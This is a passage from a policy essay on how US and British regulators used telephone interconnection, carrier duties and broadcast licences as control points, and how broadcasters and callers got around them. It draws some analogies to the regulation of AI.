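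AT&T took full advantage of that exception in its next tariff, which allowed other companies' devices only if the customer also leased a protective unit from the telephone company. Anything that sent dialling signals, such as an ordinary dial telephone, still had to come from the telephone company. *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* (Blevins, 2016) describes how the FCC needed several more proceedings, and two court victories over state regulators, to make the 1968 decision work. By the late 1970s the FCC's rules required carriers to accept any harmless device that met published standards, and customers could connect one with a standard plug.

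These rules kept a control point where customers' equipment connected to the network, but took it away from AT&T. Manufacturers now had to meet a public standard, and AT&T could no longer reject a product just because it came from a competitor. Lawrence reports in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI* that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and credits the open market with the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. Much of that growth came while AT&T was still demanding its protective unit, so even a partly enforced decision seems to have attracted new firms.

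### MCI and the Computer Inquiries

Microwave radio made long-distance competition practical because companies could link cities without laying wires. A small company, MCI, applied in 1963 to offer private business lines between St. Louis and Chicago. AT&T fought the application for six years before the FCC approved it. Other companies then applied to build nearly 2,000 microwave stations, and in 1971 the FCC opened the private-line market generally.

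MCI and the other newcomers had the same problem as the exchange in Mt. Sterling. They could build a route between two cities but could not afford to run a wire to every customer, so they needed Bell's local lines. Bell refused to connect them, arguing that those lines lay within a single state and outside the FCC's authority. The FCC had to order Bell to do so.

Meanwhile, businesses were starting to use telephone lines to reach distant computers. They complained about Bell's prices, including a three-minute minimum charge for data transmissions that might take a few seconds. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of its Computer Inquiries to decide how to regulate remote computing. Its 1971 decision left data processing unregulated and continued to regulate communications. Larger telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary, but a 1956 antitrust settlement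 kept AT&T out of the market.

In its second inquiry, completed in 1980, the FCC distinguished more clearly between basic service, which carried information unchanged, and enhanced services, which included everything more elaborate. It regulated basic service and left enhanced services unregulated. A telephone company that sold enhanced services had to offer its basic lines to competitors on equal terms.

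Blevins thinks these rules get too much credit from the many scholars who treat them as a foundation of the internet. The FCC brought only two cases under the 1971 rules, and the data business was already thriving when the agency adopted the second set. He gives more weight to the Carterfone rules, the admission of MCI and a 1976 order that let customers share and resell leased lines. He thinks the first inquiry mattered mainly because it collected thousands of pages of complaints that MCI and the FCC then used against AT&T. His argument is convincing for the years before 1980, but less so for the internet providers of the 1990s, which reached most of their customers over ordinary telephone lines under the later rules.

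### The break-up of 1984

Each of these orders required Bell to deal fairly with companies it had a strong incentive to obstruct. The Justice Department's antitrust case sought to remove that incentive. Before the break-up, according to Lawrence, AT&T controlled more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance service and 82 percent of the equipment market. It used its control of local lines, where rivals found it hardest to compete, to keep them out of the other two businesses.

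Under a settlement reached in 1982 and carried out in 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies but kept its long-distance business and its equipment maker, Western Electric. The local companies no longer had a parent that expected them to buy its equipment. The share of their equipment that they bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

Nobody had ordered them to buy elsewhere, which suggests that common ownership had kept the figure high. The comparison cannot separate the break-up from other changes in those years, such as new switching technology, and it does not show whether the equipment was better or cheaper. There is some evidence of a wider benefit. Pakes and Olley (1996) found in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* that productivity grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved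 to more productive plants. Lawrence also cites research showing that telecommunications patents became more numerous and more varied after the break-up, while Bell's laboratory produced no fewer high-quality ones.

### The leasing rules of 1996

The break-up left the local monopolies in place, each under a separate company. Connection to their networks could not end these monopolies on its own, because a new company with a few customers on each street could not afford to wire a whole suburb.

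The Telecommunications Act of 1996 therefore went further and let newcomers lease parts of the established company's network at low regulated rates, so that they could share its low cost per customer. In principle, a newcomer could win customers first and build its own lines later. The Act also let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed companies.

Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who both worked at the FCC while these rules were being argued over, consider the leasing scheme a costly failure. They argue that it gave both sides less reason to invest, since newcomers could rent what they might have built and established companies had to share whatever they added. Courts repeatedly found that the FCC had not justified how much sharing it required, and one dismissed the result as "completely synthetic competition". Strong competition eventually came from cable and mobile companies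 with their own networks. Pai adds that in 2013 only a small fraction of residential customers subscribed to services that depended on leasing.

These criticisms show that leasing did not produce the companies that finally challenged the local monopolies, but not how it affected prices in the meantime, on which a defence of the scheme would naturally rest. The critics think much better of the simpler rules. Nuechterlein and Shelanski say that the right to keep a telephone number was well worth its modest cost, and that compulsory connection greatly increased the value of MCI's service. Cable and mobile companies also needed both rules, because few people would have bought a telephone that could not reach Bell's customers. A duty to connect is also easier to enforce than a duty to lease, which requires the regulator to decide what the company must share and set a price for each part.

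### Refusing calls from unlisted carriers

For most of this history, regulators tried to stop companies from refusing connections, but the FCC now requires companies to refuse them for illegal automated calls, or robocalls.

Carriers must certify in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database that they have a programme to prevent illegal calls and use a system for verifying caller numbers. Carriers must refuse traffic sent directly by any unlisted provider. The FCC may never find the person behind a scam, who could be in another country, but the calls have to enter the American network through some carrier. The FCC can effectively cut that carrier off by removing it from the database.

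In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to correct deficient entries in its Robocall Mitigation Database or explain why it should not remove them from the database. It later removed 185 of those providers, and a removed provider needs the approval of two FCC bureaus to return. On 25 August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 providers, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

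Other removals followed investigations of particular companies. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes a provider that failed to deal with suspected illegal traffic or cooperate with the FCC. The FCC gave carriers directly downstream 30 days to block the provider's traffic. TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) reports that the FCC most recently removed a group of 14 companies and gave other carriers two days to block them.

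The number of removals is a poor measure of how many illegal calls the system has stopped, because many of the removed providers had only failed to keep their paperwork in order. A banned operator can also evade removal fairly easily if it can register again under another name. When the FCC (2026) proposed stricter filing rules in July, it acknowledged that its rules had to keep ahead of bad actors who enter or re-enter the database.

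A rule against unlisted carriers also does not stop illegal calls that an established carrier lets through. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI-cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in it. Lingo Telecom, the established carrier that put the calls on the network, had vouched for the false caller number. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. The FCC could punish those responsible afterwards because the calls had passed through a company that kept records and had a licence it could lose.

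### Wiretaps and Salt Typhoon

Carriers also have to help the government carry out wiretaps. By the early 1990s digital switches and mobile telephones were making these harder, and in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It requires carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate a particular customer's communications and deliver them to an agency with legal authority, such as a court order.

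The power to single out any customer's calls can also attract intruders. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large US telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records and some private communications, and obtained information about wiretaps that American agencies had requested. CALEA was not responsible for all of the theft, since telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes. But a foreign government can use a list of wiretap requests to learn which of its agents the police are watching.

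### Does enforcement need a single control point?

Lawrence uses this system to argue that AI can be policed even if many companies offer it, which some people doubt. He was policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division when he wrote his essay, but the views were his own. He says that the three largest American mobile companies together answer thousands of law-enforcement requests a day, and that smaller ones answer them too. The companies have set up dedicated offices and standard ways of supplying data, and the police have learned to work with each company's system. In his view, a government can have both competition and security if it and the companies spend enough on enforcement.

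The evidence partly supports this. The government can carry out wiretaps without a monopoly like the old Bell System, but each mobile company is still a control point for its own customers, and there are only a few large ones. The volume of requests measures how heavily the system is used, but not how much crime it prevents.

Robocalls are a harder test because they involve thousands of carriers, some of which profit from the illegal traffic. The FCC could not rely on all of them to cooperate, so it created a central list and made the honest carriers enforce it. Competition among carriers survived, but enforcement came to depend on a new government-run control point. Salt Typhoon adds a drawback that Lawrence could not have considered in an essay published in early 2024, which is that every carrier required to have a wiretap system must also protect it.

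Lawrence accepts that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Most telephone companies operate within one country, whereas AI companies often serve users worldwide. He also notes that people could remove the restrictions from a model with published weights. If someone runs such a model on their own computer, there is no equivalent of a telephone company for the police to send a request to, and no connection to cut.

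## How did the broadcast licence enforce rules?

The owner of an early radio station needed a transmitter, an aerial and a frequency that nobody nearby was using, but no connection to anyone else's network. Congress had required a licence to transmit since 1912, which gave the United States a potential control point when broadcasting took off in the early 1920s. But the official who issued the licences turned out to have no power to refuse them.

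### A licence that nobody could refuse

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 for wireless telegraphy. The Act made it a crime to transmit without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, and it set out the technical rules itself instead of leaving them to him.

In 1921 Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, refused a new licence to a company that sent telegrams by wireless from New York. He said he could find no wavelength for it that would avoid interfering with other stations. The company sued and won. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), Judge Van Orsdel held that Hoover could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference but had to issue the licence. The judge quoted a congressional committee that had described the licensing system as a way of listing the country's wireless stations, much like the papers the government issued to 25,000 merchant ships.

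Hoover thought he could still assign wavelengths. He first put all broadcasters on two frequencies, then spread them over 96 channels, and finally made stations share channels by limiting their power and hours. By November 1925, almost 600 stations occupied every channel, and another 175 applicants were waiting.

The Zenith Radio Corporation, near Chicago, had a licence to broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. Zenith broadcast at other times and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted it. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson found for the company. He held that Congress had not let the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, add rules of his own and had given him no standard for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric. That July the Acting Attorney General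 advised Hoover that he had no general authority to limit a broadcaster's frequency, hours or transmitting power, or to issue licences that expired.

Hoover gave up the next day and asked stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the following seven months, while existing stations changed frequency and raised their power as they liked. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1943 that, as a result, "nobody could be heard."

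Hoover probably never had the powers he lost in 1926, but most stations kept to his assignments while they believed he had them. Stations also had an interest in clear channels, but that was not enough on its own, because a station that moved to a better frequency got all the benefit while much of the interference fell on its neighbours.

### What the 1927 Act added

Congress passed a stopgap in July 1926, but President Calvin Coolidge did not sign it until December. The stopgap limited broadcasting licences to 90 days and made every applicant sign away any claim to a wavelength based on earlier use. The Radio Act of February 1927, reprinted in full in *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984), kept the waiver, so stations could use channels but not own them. Without that rule, early broadcasters might have acquired frequencies by using them first, much as settlers acquired land.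 An Illinois court had already protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer on roughly that basis.

The Act gave licensing power to a new five-member Federal Radio Commission (FRC). No more than three members could belong to one party, and none could have a financial interest in radio. A broadcasting licence could last at most three years. The FRC could grant or renew one only if it found that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress borrowed from laws on public utilities and did not define. If the FRC could not make that finding, it had to hold a hearing.

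Enforcement was much easier for the FRC because licences expired. To revoke a licence early, the FRC needed a specific ground, such as a false statement or a broken rule. It had to give 30 days' notice, and a station that asked for a hearing kept its licence until the hearing was over. At renewal, however, the station had to prove it deserved to continue.

The Act also denied the FRC any power to censor and forbade it to interfere with free speech on the radio. This was hard to reconcile with its duty to judge whether a station served the public, since a station's main activity is broadcasting programmes.

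The FRC used its new power quickly, because there were still too many stations. At first it usually issued licences for only 90 days. In 1928, when it also drew up a new frequency plan, it called on 164 stations to justify their existence. After two weeks of hearings there were 62 fewer broadcasters, and fewer than half of the 164 had avoided any penalty or restriction. When some stations pointed out that the FRC had renewed their licences before, it replied that the public should not have to live with an earlier mistake.

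### Brinkley's prescriptions

John Brinkley of Milford, Kansas, made a fortune by implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their sexual vigour. According to Kahn, Brinkley had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills. He also controlled KFKB, one of the country's most popular radio stations.

For three half-hours a day, Brinkley read out listeners' letters about their symptoms, diagnosed them and prescribed remedies. The remedies had numbers instead of names, and listeners could buy them only from druggists in an association he had founded. On 1 April 1930 he dealt with 44 patients and told 34 of them to buy at least one of his products. The druggists paid a fee on each sale, which went to the station. In *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931), Judge Robb gave the station's income for three months as $37,901. About 91 percent came from the druggists and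 Brinkley's hospital.

The FRC voted three to two against renewal in June 1930. It found that Brinkley endangered public health by prescribing for patients he had never seen, and that he ran the station for his own benefit. Robb's court upheld the decision. Robb reasoned that the FRC had to consider the quality of a station's service because frequencies were limited, and that a station's past conduct was good evidence of its future conduct. He held that refusing renewal was not censorship because the FRC had not examined any programme before Brinkley broadcast it.

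That difference is real but narrow. Brinkley could say what he liked until his licence expired, and then he lost the whole station, including the entertainment that the court called unobjectionable. Robb also did not discuss the Act's more general protection of free speech.

The FRC had a strong public health case against Brinkley. Patients were writing to him because they had heard him on the radio, and the FRC could take him off the air, which a medical board could not do. The main alternative was for Kansas to act against him as a doctor, which would have been closer to the source of the harm, as Solum and Chung advise. The FRC's decision did not silence him immediately, because the court let him broadcast until it had decided his appeal. He later reached American listeners from stations in Mexico.

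*Radio Doings*, a magazine of the time, presented the judgment as a warning to other broadcasters. It reported that the FRC could now step in whenever a station's advertising went too far in amount or character, which would have worried many stations that advertised only harmless products such as soap.

### Shuler's sermons

Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his church's station, KGEF, to denounce people he considered corrupt. When the licence came up for renewal in 1930, many citizens objected. An FRC examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewal, but the commissioners refused it.

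In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n* (1932), Judge Groner upheld the refusal. His opinion listed Shuler's attacks on judges, the bar association, the board of health and the Roman Catholic Church, and his slighting remarks about Jews. Courts had twice convicted Shuler of trying to obstruct justice in his radio talks. He once announced that he had damaging information about an unnamed prominent man and would reveal it unless he received a hundred dollars, and several people sent money.

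Some of this was punishable under ordinary law. Demanding money for silence, for example, looks a lot like blackmail. But the American constitution protects criticism of judges and churches in print. In 1931 the Supreme Court had stopped Minnesota from closing a newspaper that made similar accusations against officials. Groner cited that decision but found Shuler's case different, because Shuler was still free to make his accusations and had no right to a radio frequency for making them.

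A newspaper that loses a libel case pays damages and publishes again the next day, whereas Shuler lost the station. His case was also weaker support for the FRC's power than Brinkley's, because the people he had defamed could sue him and the examiner who heard the witnesses thought he should keep his licence.

Stations could expect little help on appeal. In 1930 Congress told the appeals court to accept the FRC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* cites an expert who in 1938 called the chances of a successful appeal "infinitesimal", since the court had set aside the regulator's findings only once in seven years. Around that time, however, the judges started to require detailed reasons from the regulator.

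### Controlling networks through their stations

The FCC replaced the FRC in 1934 and took over its licensing powers. By then the networks, which sent programmes by wire to stations across the country, held much of the industry's power. The law required a licence to run a station but not to run a network.

At the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to or had contracts with the three national networks, NBC, CBS and Mutual. Stations tied to NBC and CBS had more than 85 percent of the country's night-time transmitting power. After an investigation with 73 days of hearings, the FCC objected to several terms in the networks' contracts.

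One term in the network contracts stopped a station from carrying any other network's programmes. In 1939 Mutual had the exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to stations tied to NBC and CBS in places that had no other station. NBC and CBS enforced their contracts, so thousands of people could not hear the games. Another term stopped a network from offering a programme to a second station in the same area, even if the first had turned it down. Listeners in Buffalo missed a popular discussion programme for this reason, although a local station wanted to carry it. NBC and CBS also bound stations for five years, although station licences lasted three years at most. The networks could leave on a year's notice.

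In 1941 the FCC adopted a set of rules, and under nearly all of them it would refuse a licence to a station that had a certain kind of contract with a network. Stations had to be free to carry other networks' programmes, reject unsuitable ones and set their own advertising rates. They could not commit to a network for more than two years.

The rules worked through the stations' self-interest. A network needed stations to reach listeners, and no sensible station would sign a contract that put its licence at risk. NBC and CBS also had a lot to lose, because they held licences for 18 stations between them, most on the best channels at the highest permitted power.

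The networks sued, arguing that the FCC's only job was to keep stations from interfering with one another. The Supreme Court disagreed in *NBC v. United States* (1943), reasoning that because there was not enough room for everyone who wanted to broadcast, the FCC also had to decide who would make the best use of the frequencies. The Court rejected the networks' free-speech argument too. NBC then sold one of its two networks, which became ABC.

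Skorup and Kane (2016), in *The FCC and Quasi–Common Carriage*, count the network rules among several powers that the FCC took on without express authority from Congress. They have a point about the FCC's habits, but the network rules are not their best example, because the 1934 Act allowed "special regulations" for stations engaged in network broadcasting. The rules were also a fairer use of the licence than the decisions against Brinkley and Shuler, because the FCC published the rules in advance and a station could comply by changing a contract.

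### The fairness doctrine and Red Lion

The FCC was less restrained in regulating what stations broadcast. In January 1941 it ruled that a station could not take sides on public controversies. Communications historian John (2025) suggests that without this rule, American radio coverage of the Second World War would have been more contentious.

In 1949 the FCC replaced the ban with a policy later called the fairness doctrine. Stations could now express opinions, but they had to give time to controversial issues of public importance and air opposing views on them. The station could choose the speakers and the format. The FCC later also required stations to offer free airtime to people whose character they had attacked. A separate rule, in force since 1927, required a station that let one candidate for office use its airtime to offer the same opportunity to the others.

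This last duty led to the main constitutional test. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for time to reply, and the FCC ruled that the station had to give it to him whether or not he paid. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* in 1969.

The Court reasoned that the government had to exclude most would-be broadcasters because there were many more of them than there were frequencies. Since the government could have made them all share the frequencies, each with a small part of the day or week, it could also take the milder step of giving one person the licence on condition that others were sometimes heard. The Court put the rights of listeners above those of the broadcaster.

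Five years later the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. Even in a town with one newspaper and several radio stations, only the stations had to give their critics airtime.

The FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it discouraged the debate it was supposed to encourage, and that the growing number of stations and other media had weakened the argument from scarcity. The first conclusion is plausible because the FCC rarely punished a station for ignoring an issue, but a station that covered one could face complaints, legal bills and demands for free time. This made it safest for stations to avoid controversial issues.

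The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. The FCC (2026) still quotes it and argues that scarcity is a particular problem in television because there are far fewer television than radio stations.

### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase had attacked the scarcity argument ten years before *Red Lion*, in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He pointed out that nearly everything of value is scarce, including land, steel and paper, yet governments do not usually choose who gets these things by comparing the users' merits. People buy them, and the price rises until the amount people want matches the amount available.

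Suppose the licence for a frequency in a city is free, and twenty people apply. The frequency looks very scarce. If the government auctions the licence instead, most applicants drop out as the price rises, and at $500,000 perhaps only one is left. There is still only one frequency, but nobody has had to decide whose programmes are best.

Coase also explained the chaos of 1926 differently, as the result of unclear rights to frequencies. Farming would be chaotic too if anyone could plant crops on a field and anyone else could then build a house on it, and the cure would be to establish who owned the field. He thought clear rights to frequencies, which holders could enforce in court and sell, would deal with interference without any control of programmes.

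This is a very good answer to the claim that scarcity alone justifies control of content. The United States has since tested part of his proposal. Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, and one that moved former television frequencies to wireless broadband raised $19.8 billion.

An auction does not address everything the FCC cared about, however. The highest bidder might already own the other stations in town, or might ignore listeners whom advertisers don't want to reach. Competition law could deal with the first problem and subsidies with the second, but only if a government were willing to use them.

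Coase's scheme would also have removed the control point, because someone who owns a frequency outright never has to apply to renew it. Rules against interference would have survived, since owners could sue each other, but the FCC could not have used renewals to change network contracts or demand a right of reply.

### Why a rare penalty still worked

After the early purges, the FCC seldom refused to renew a licence. Even if the 660 commercial stations of 1938 had renewed only every three years, the FCC would have handled 220 renewals a year, and one refusal a year would have been less than half of one percent. Refusals over programmes were rarer still. Kahn notes that these cases also involved other misconduct, usually lying to the FCC, and that the courts tended to rely on the lying. In 1962, for example, the FCC refused to renew the licence of a South Carolina station that had broadcast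 a disc jockey's vulgar jokes. The appeals court upheld the decision because the owner had made false statements about the jokes.

In 1946 the Supreme Court held that the FCC could refuse to renew a station's licence over false statements, even if the facts they concealed would not have affected its decision. Stations therefore had a strong reason to answer the FCC's questions truthfully, which helped it find other violations.

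A small chance of refusal could still affect what a station broadcast, because the loss would be so large. Consider an owner deciding whether to run a controversial programme. Let *h* be the chance that it leads to a renewal hearing and *H* the cost of the hearing in legal fees and bad publicity. Let *r* be the chance that the station loses its licence and *V* the value of the station. The expected cost of the programme is then

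*h* × *H* + *r* × *V*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that airing a programme carries a one in 20 chance of a hearing that costs $40,000, and a one in 400 chance of losing a station worth $2 million. The expected cost is $2,000 plus $5,000, or $7,000. An owner who expects to make an extra $4,000 from the programme will drop it, even though only one owner in 400 would lose their licence. The 1927 Act's fine for breaking one of the regulator's rules was at most $500, so a one in 20 chance of having to pay it would have an expected cost of at most $25.

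The hearing was itself a punishment. Variety (1940), in its radio directory, described how the FCC influenced programmes through commissioners' statements and letters from its legal department. These carried the threat of a hearing, harmful publicity and perhaps the loss of the station. The previous edition, Variety (1939), pointed out that a broadcaster accused of a crime, such as broadcasting obscene language, could have a jury trial and other protections that a renewal hearing lacked. The vagueness of "public interest" made matters worse, because cautious owners could not tell exactly what was forbidden and had to avoid anything that might be.

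Broadcasters called this informal pressure "regulation by raised eyebrow". In 1975 the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, under pressure from members of Congress, urged the industry to curb sex and violence on television. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) then changed its code to discourage unsuitable programmes in the early evening. A federal judge found that the change violated the First Amendment because the industry had acted under threat from the government, but a higher court set the judgment aside on jurisdictional grounds.

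The FCC could also reward stations with an easy renewal. In 1963 and 1964 it tried to make the NAB's voluntary limits on advertising time binding, but broadcasters defeated the proposal. The FCC later used similar limits as guidelines for which renewals its staff could approve without sending them to the commissioners. A station that kept within the limits could avoid an expensive delay, and the FCC got much of what it had wanted without a binding rule.

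Kahn thinks the effect of these methods is hard to measure, and he is right. Most owners would never have broadcast anything like Brinkley's question box, and advertisers and listeners punish stations that offend them. The change to the NAB code is better evidence of their effect than a general lack of controversy, because it followed a specific request from the FCC's chairman.

The threat of losing a licence is weaker now. The U.S. Code allows terms of up to eight years, so most stations face renewal much less often than before. Since 1996, a rival can apply for a station's frequency at renewal only after the FCC has decided against the existing owner. REC Networks, which advises small radio stations, tells them that the FCC has historically dismissed objections to programme content promptly and renewed the licence. How much a station worries about its programmes therefore depends heavily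 on whether it expects the current commissioners to do the same.

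## How did people and new technologies get around the control points?

Some control points lasted much longer than others. The US government has controlled cable landings through licences since 1921, whereas short-wave radio made General Electric's alternator obsolete within about seven years of the Navy's intervention. The FCC can still refuse to license a broadcaster, but a determined broadcaster could get around that power almost at once by moving the transmitter abroad.

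### Brinkley's Mexican stations

John Brinkley, the Kansas doctor who prescribed by radio, lost his appeal in 1931. By the end of that year he was broadcasting again, this time from XER, his new station in Villa Acuña, Mexico, across the river from Del Rio, Texas. WNYC Studios' *The X Factor* explains that Mexico welcomed him as a chance to get back at the United States and Canada, which had taken most of the valuable frequencies for themselves in the late 1920s.

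The Federal Radio Commission was now worse off. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1933), a trade newsletter, reported that Brinkley was seriously interfering with American stations and was thought to reach much more of the country than he had from Kansas. Norman Baker, who had lost his Iowa station and ran a hospital that supposedly cured cancer, was preparing to follow Brinkley to Mexico.

American officials had no power over XER's transmitter, but Brinkley spoke from a hotel in Del Rio, Texas, and a telephone line carried his voice to the station. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress required an FCC permit for anyone using an American studio to supply programmes to a foreign station that Americans could regularly hear. Radio World calls this the "Brinkley Rule". According to the Whitehead Museum's *Radio XER & XERA*, Brinkley responded to the ban on his telephone line by recording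 his talks on aluminium discs and shipping them to the station. He kept his audience, although he could no longer speak live from Texas.

The rule has been more useful against companies that want to obey the law. More than seventy years later, the FCC's *In the Matter of Broadcast Company of the Americas, LLC* (2006) dealt with two companies seeking permits to send programmes to the same Mexican station.

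Only Mexico could shut Brinkley's stations. It closed XER in February 1934 under new regulations against foreign studios, but he opened XERA the next year. By 1938, according to the archival directory SNAC, XERA had a 500,000-watt transmitter, ten times as powerful as the FCC normally allowed. Mexico closed XERA in late 1941.

By then, a treaty had given Mexico channels of its own to protect. The United States, Canada, Mexico, Cuba and other countries had agreed in Havana in 1937 to divide up the broadcasting frequencies, and the agreement took effect in March 1941. The timing suggests that the treaty helped to end XERA, although Mexico had closed XER without one. Border broadcasting continued after Brinkley died, and the disc jockey Wolfman Jack later used a station in Tijuana to reach American listeners.

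### British offshore radio

British broadcasters found a haven offshore. In March 1964 Radio Caroline began transmitting pop music from a ship off the Essex coast, just outside territorial waters. The BBC played little pop, partly because of limits on how much recorded music it could broadcast. According to a Gallup poll cited by the National Archives (2017), more than 6.25 million of the 19 million adults within range listened to Caroline in its first three weeks. Other stations followed on ships and abandoned wartime forts.

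The government complained that the stations used other countries' frequencies and endangered shipping. In February 1965, a lightship could not send an urgent report for about 30 minutes because both of its frequencies were blocked, one of them by an offshore station. Johnnie Walker, a Caroline disc jockey, later dismissed the safety claims as government spin. Ministers also accused the stations of stealing music by not paying royalties. Walker said the stations had offered to pay and the record companies had refused.

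Edward Short, the minister responsible for broadcasting, told Parliament in 1967 that no country would dream of interfering with a ship on the high seas, according to Hansard, the record of its debates. The government instead acted against people on land who helped the offshore stations. A 1965 European agreement had taken the same approach, under which each country would punish its own people for providing the stations with equipment, supplies, programme material or advertising.

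The *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* put the agreement into British law. The Act made it a crime to repair a station's transmitter, ferry its staff or knowingly supply anything for the comfort of the people on board. It also banned advertising on the stations and publishing their programme times. If a broadcast implied that a company had sponsored the entertainment, the company had to prove that it had not. The maximum prison sentence was two years.

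Eight stations were operating off the United Kingdom a month before the Act took effect, Short told MPs in Hansard (1967). All except Caroline closed by the deadline, midnight on 14 August. Caroline's two ships kept broadcasting until March 1968, when financial problems stopped them. The government got almost everything it wanted without boarding a ship, because the stations depended on advertising and many of their advertisers were well-known companies that could not risk prosecution. Brinkley had been harder to cut off from funding because he was advertising his own medical business.

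The BBC also changed its service on 30 September 1967, launching Radio 1 for pop music and turning its three older services into Radios 2, 3 and 4. Paul Bryan, an opposition MP, had objected that the government was taking away a programme 20 million people enjoyed without a reasonable replacement. TIME's *Radio* reported that the BBC had hired 15 people from the offshore stations, more than half of Radio 1's new staff. Finding a frequency was harder. Radio 1 took over one that the BBC had used to improve reception of an existing service, so some listeners heard that service less well or needed a new set.

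Radio 1 probably made the ban easier for listeners to accept, but it can't explain the closures, since most came six weeks before it went on the air. It also didn't satisfy people who wanted commercial radio. In a Gallup survey that Bryan quoted, 62 percent thought local stations should be able to carry advertising. Britain's first licensed commercial station, the London Broadcasting Company, opened in 1973.

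The *Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* did not end offshore radio for good. Caroline was back at sea in the 1970s, and in 1990 Parliament added a section that extended the Act to broadcasts from certain parts of the high seas.

### Call-back and internet calls

In the 1990s many countries still gave one telephone company a monopoly on international calls, and it often charged far more than the calls cost to provide. Foreign competitors also got around these monopolies, using call-back services. A customer in Kenya, for example, dialled a number in the United States, let it ring and hung up, which cost nothing. A computer there rang back and gave the customer an American dial tone, so the next call was charged at American prices.

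Kelly (1996), in *Call-Back, Cash-Back?*, estimated that call-back carried about 600 million minutes in 1995. This was around 1 percent of traffic, but it had grown at least tenfold in two years. Most of the 26 countries that had stated whether call-back was legal said it was not, and in all 26 the main national company had a monopoly on international calls.

The compliance and bypass model shows why such a ban was hard to enforce. Kelly gives an example in which a direct call costs $2.00 a minute and call-back costs $1.33. For a five-minute call, the cost of complying, *c*, is then $10, and the cost of bypass, *b*, is $6.65. If call-back is legal, the caller uses it and saves $3.35. A ban adds an expected penalty, *p* × *F*, to the cost of bypass, so a caller who looks only at cost will obey it only if

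$10 < $6.65 + *p* × *F*.

The expected penalty therefore has to exceed $3.35 a call. With a hypothetical fine of $100, the authorities would have to catch more than about one call in 30. This would have been difficult, because call-back calls appeared in the traffic figures as ordinary incoming calls from the United States.

Governments might have had more success punishing the call-back companies, but most of these were American, and the FCC (2000) thought they served the public by driving down prices. For some years, the FCC still let foreign governments use its enforcement procedures against American companies that broke those governments' bans on call-back. The FCC's *Call-Back Services* says this ended in March 2003 and lists 36 countries and territories that claimed to have made call-back illegal. The monopolies could also cut their own prices, which was what the FCC wanted.

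Their main defence was that profits from international calls paid for new telephone lines in poor countries. Kelly, of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, disagreed. If a caller spends $10 on a direct call, the national company keeps $7 after paying the foreign one. If the caller spends the $10 on call-back, the national company receives $4.50 for handling the incoming call, and the caller can talk 50% longer. Kelly argued that the country as a whole need not lose anything, but this assumes that the call-back company spends about half of its revenue in that country. That share seems too high, because the business mostly needed a computer in America.

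Internet telephony soon offered an even cheaper route by sending speech as data. The ITU's *Report of the Secretary-General on IP Telephony* (2001) cites one company's estimate that it could carry calls this way for a quarter of the usual cost. Some governments banned the service, and others licensed or encouraged it. By late 2000 more than three-quarters of international calls started in countries that had opened the market to internet telephony, so the bans did not cover most of the traffic.

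In 2013, the internet service Skype alone carried 214 billion minutes of international calls between its users, compared with 547 billion for all the telephone companies, according to TeleGeography's *A Bit Over-The-Top*. *Where Did the Minutes Go?* (Brodsky, 2024) shows that the telephone companies' traffic peaked in 2014 and then declined steadily. It fell by another 5.8 percent in 2022.

### Television without a broadcast licence

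Cable channels and streaming services also got around the broadcast licence. They reach viewers by wire or over the internet, so they have no such licence to renew. The FCC restricted cable for years, partly to protect broadcasters, but it could not stop viewers from leaving broadcast television.

Broadcast channels' share of American television viewing fell below 20 percent for the first time in June 2025, to 18.5 percent, according to figures from the ratings company Nielsen reported by Fortune (2025). Some viewers came back in the autumn to watch American football. In October, broadcasters had 27.3 percent of viewing on Sundays and 22.0 percent on other days, according to TheWrap's *NFL Boosts Broadcast Viewership Share to 22.9% in October* (2025). In February 2026, broadcasters had 21.7 percent, cable 20 percent and streaming 48 percent, according to Aune's *Streaming Takes the Top Spot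 for Another Month* (2026).

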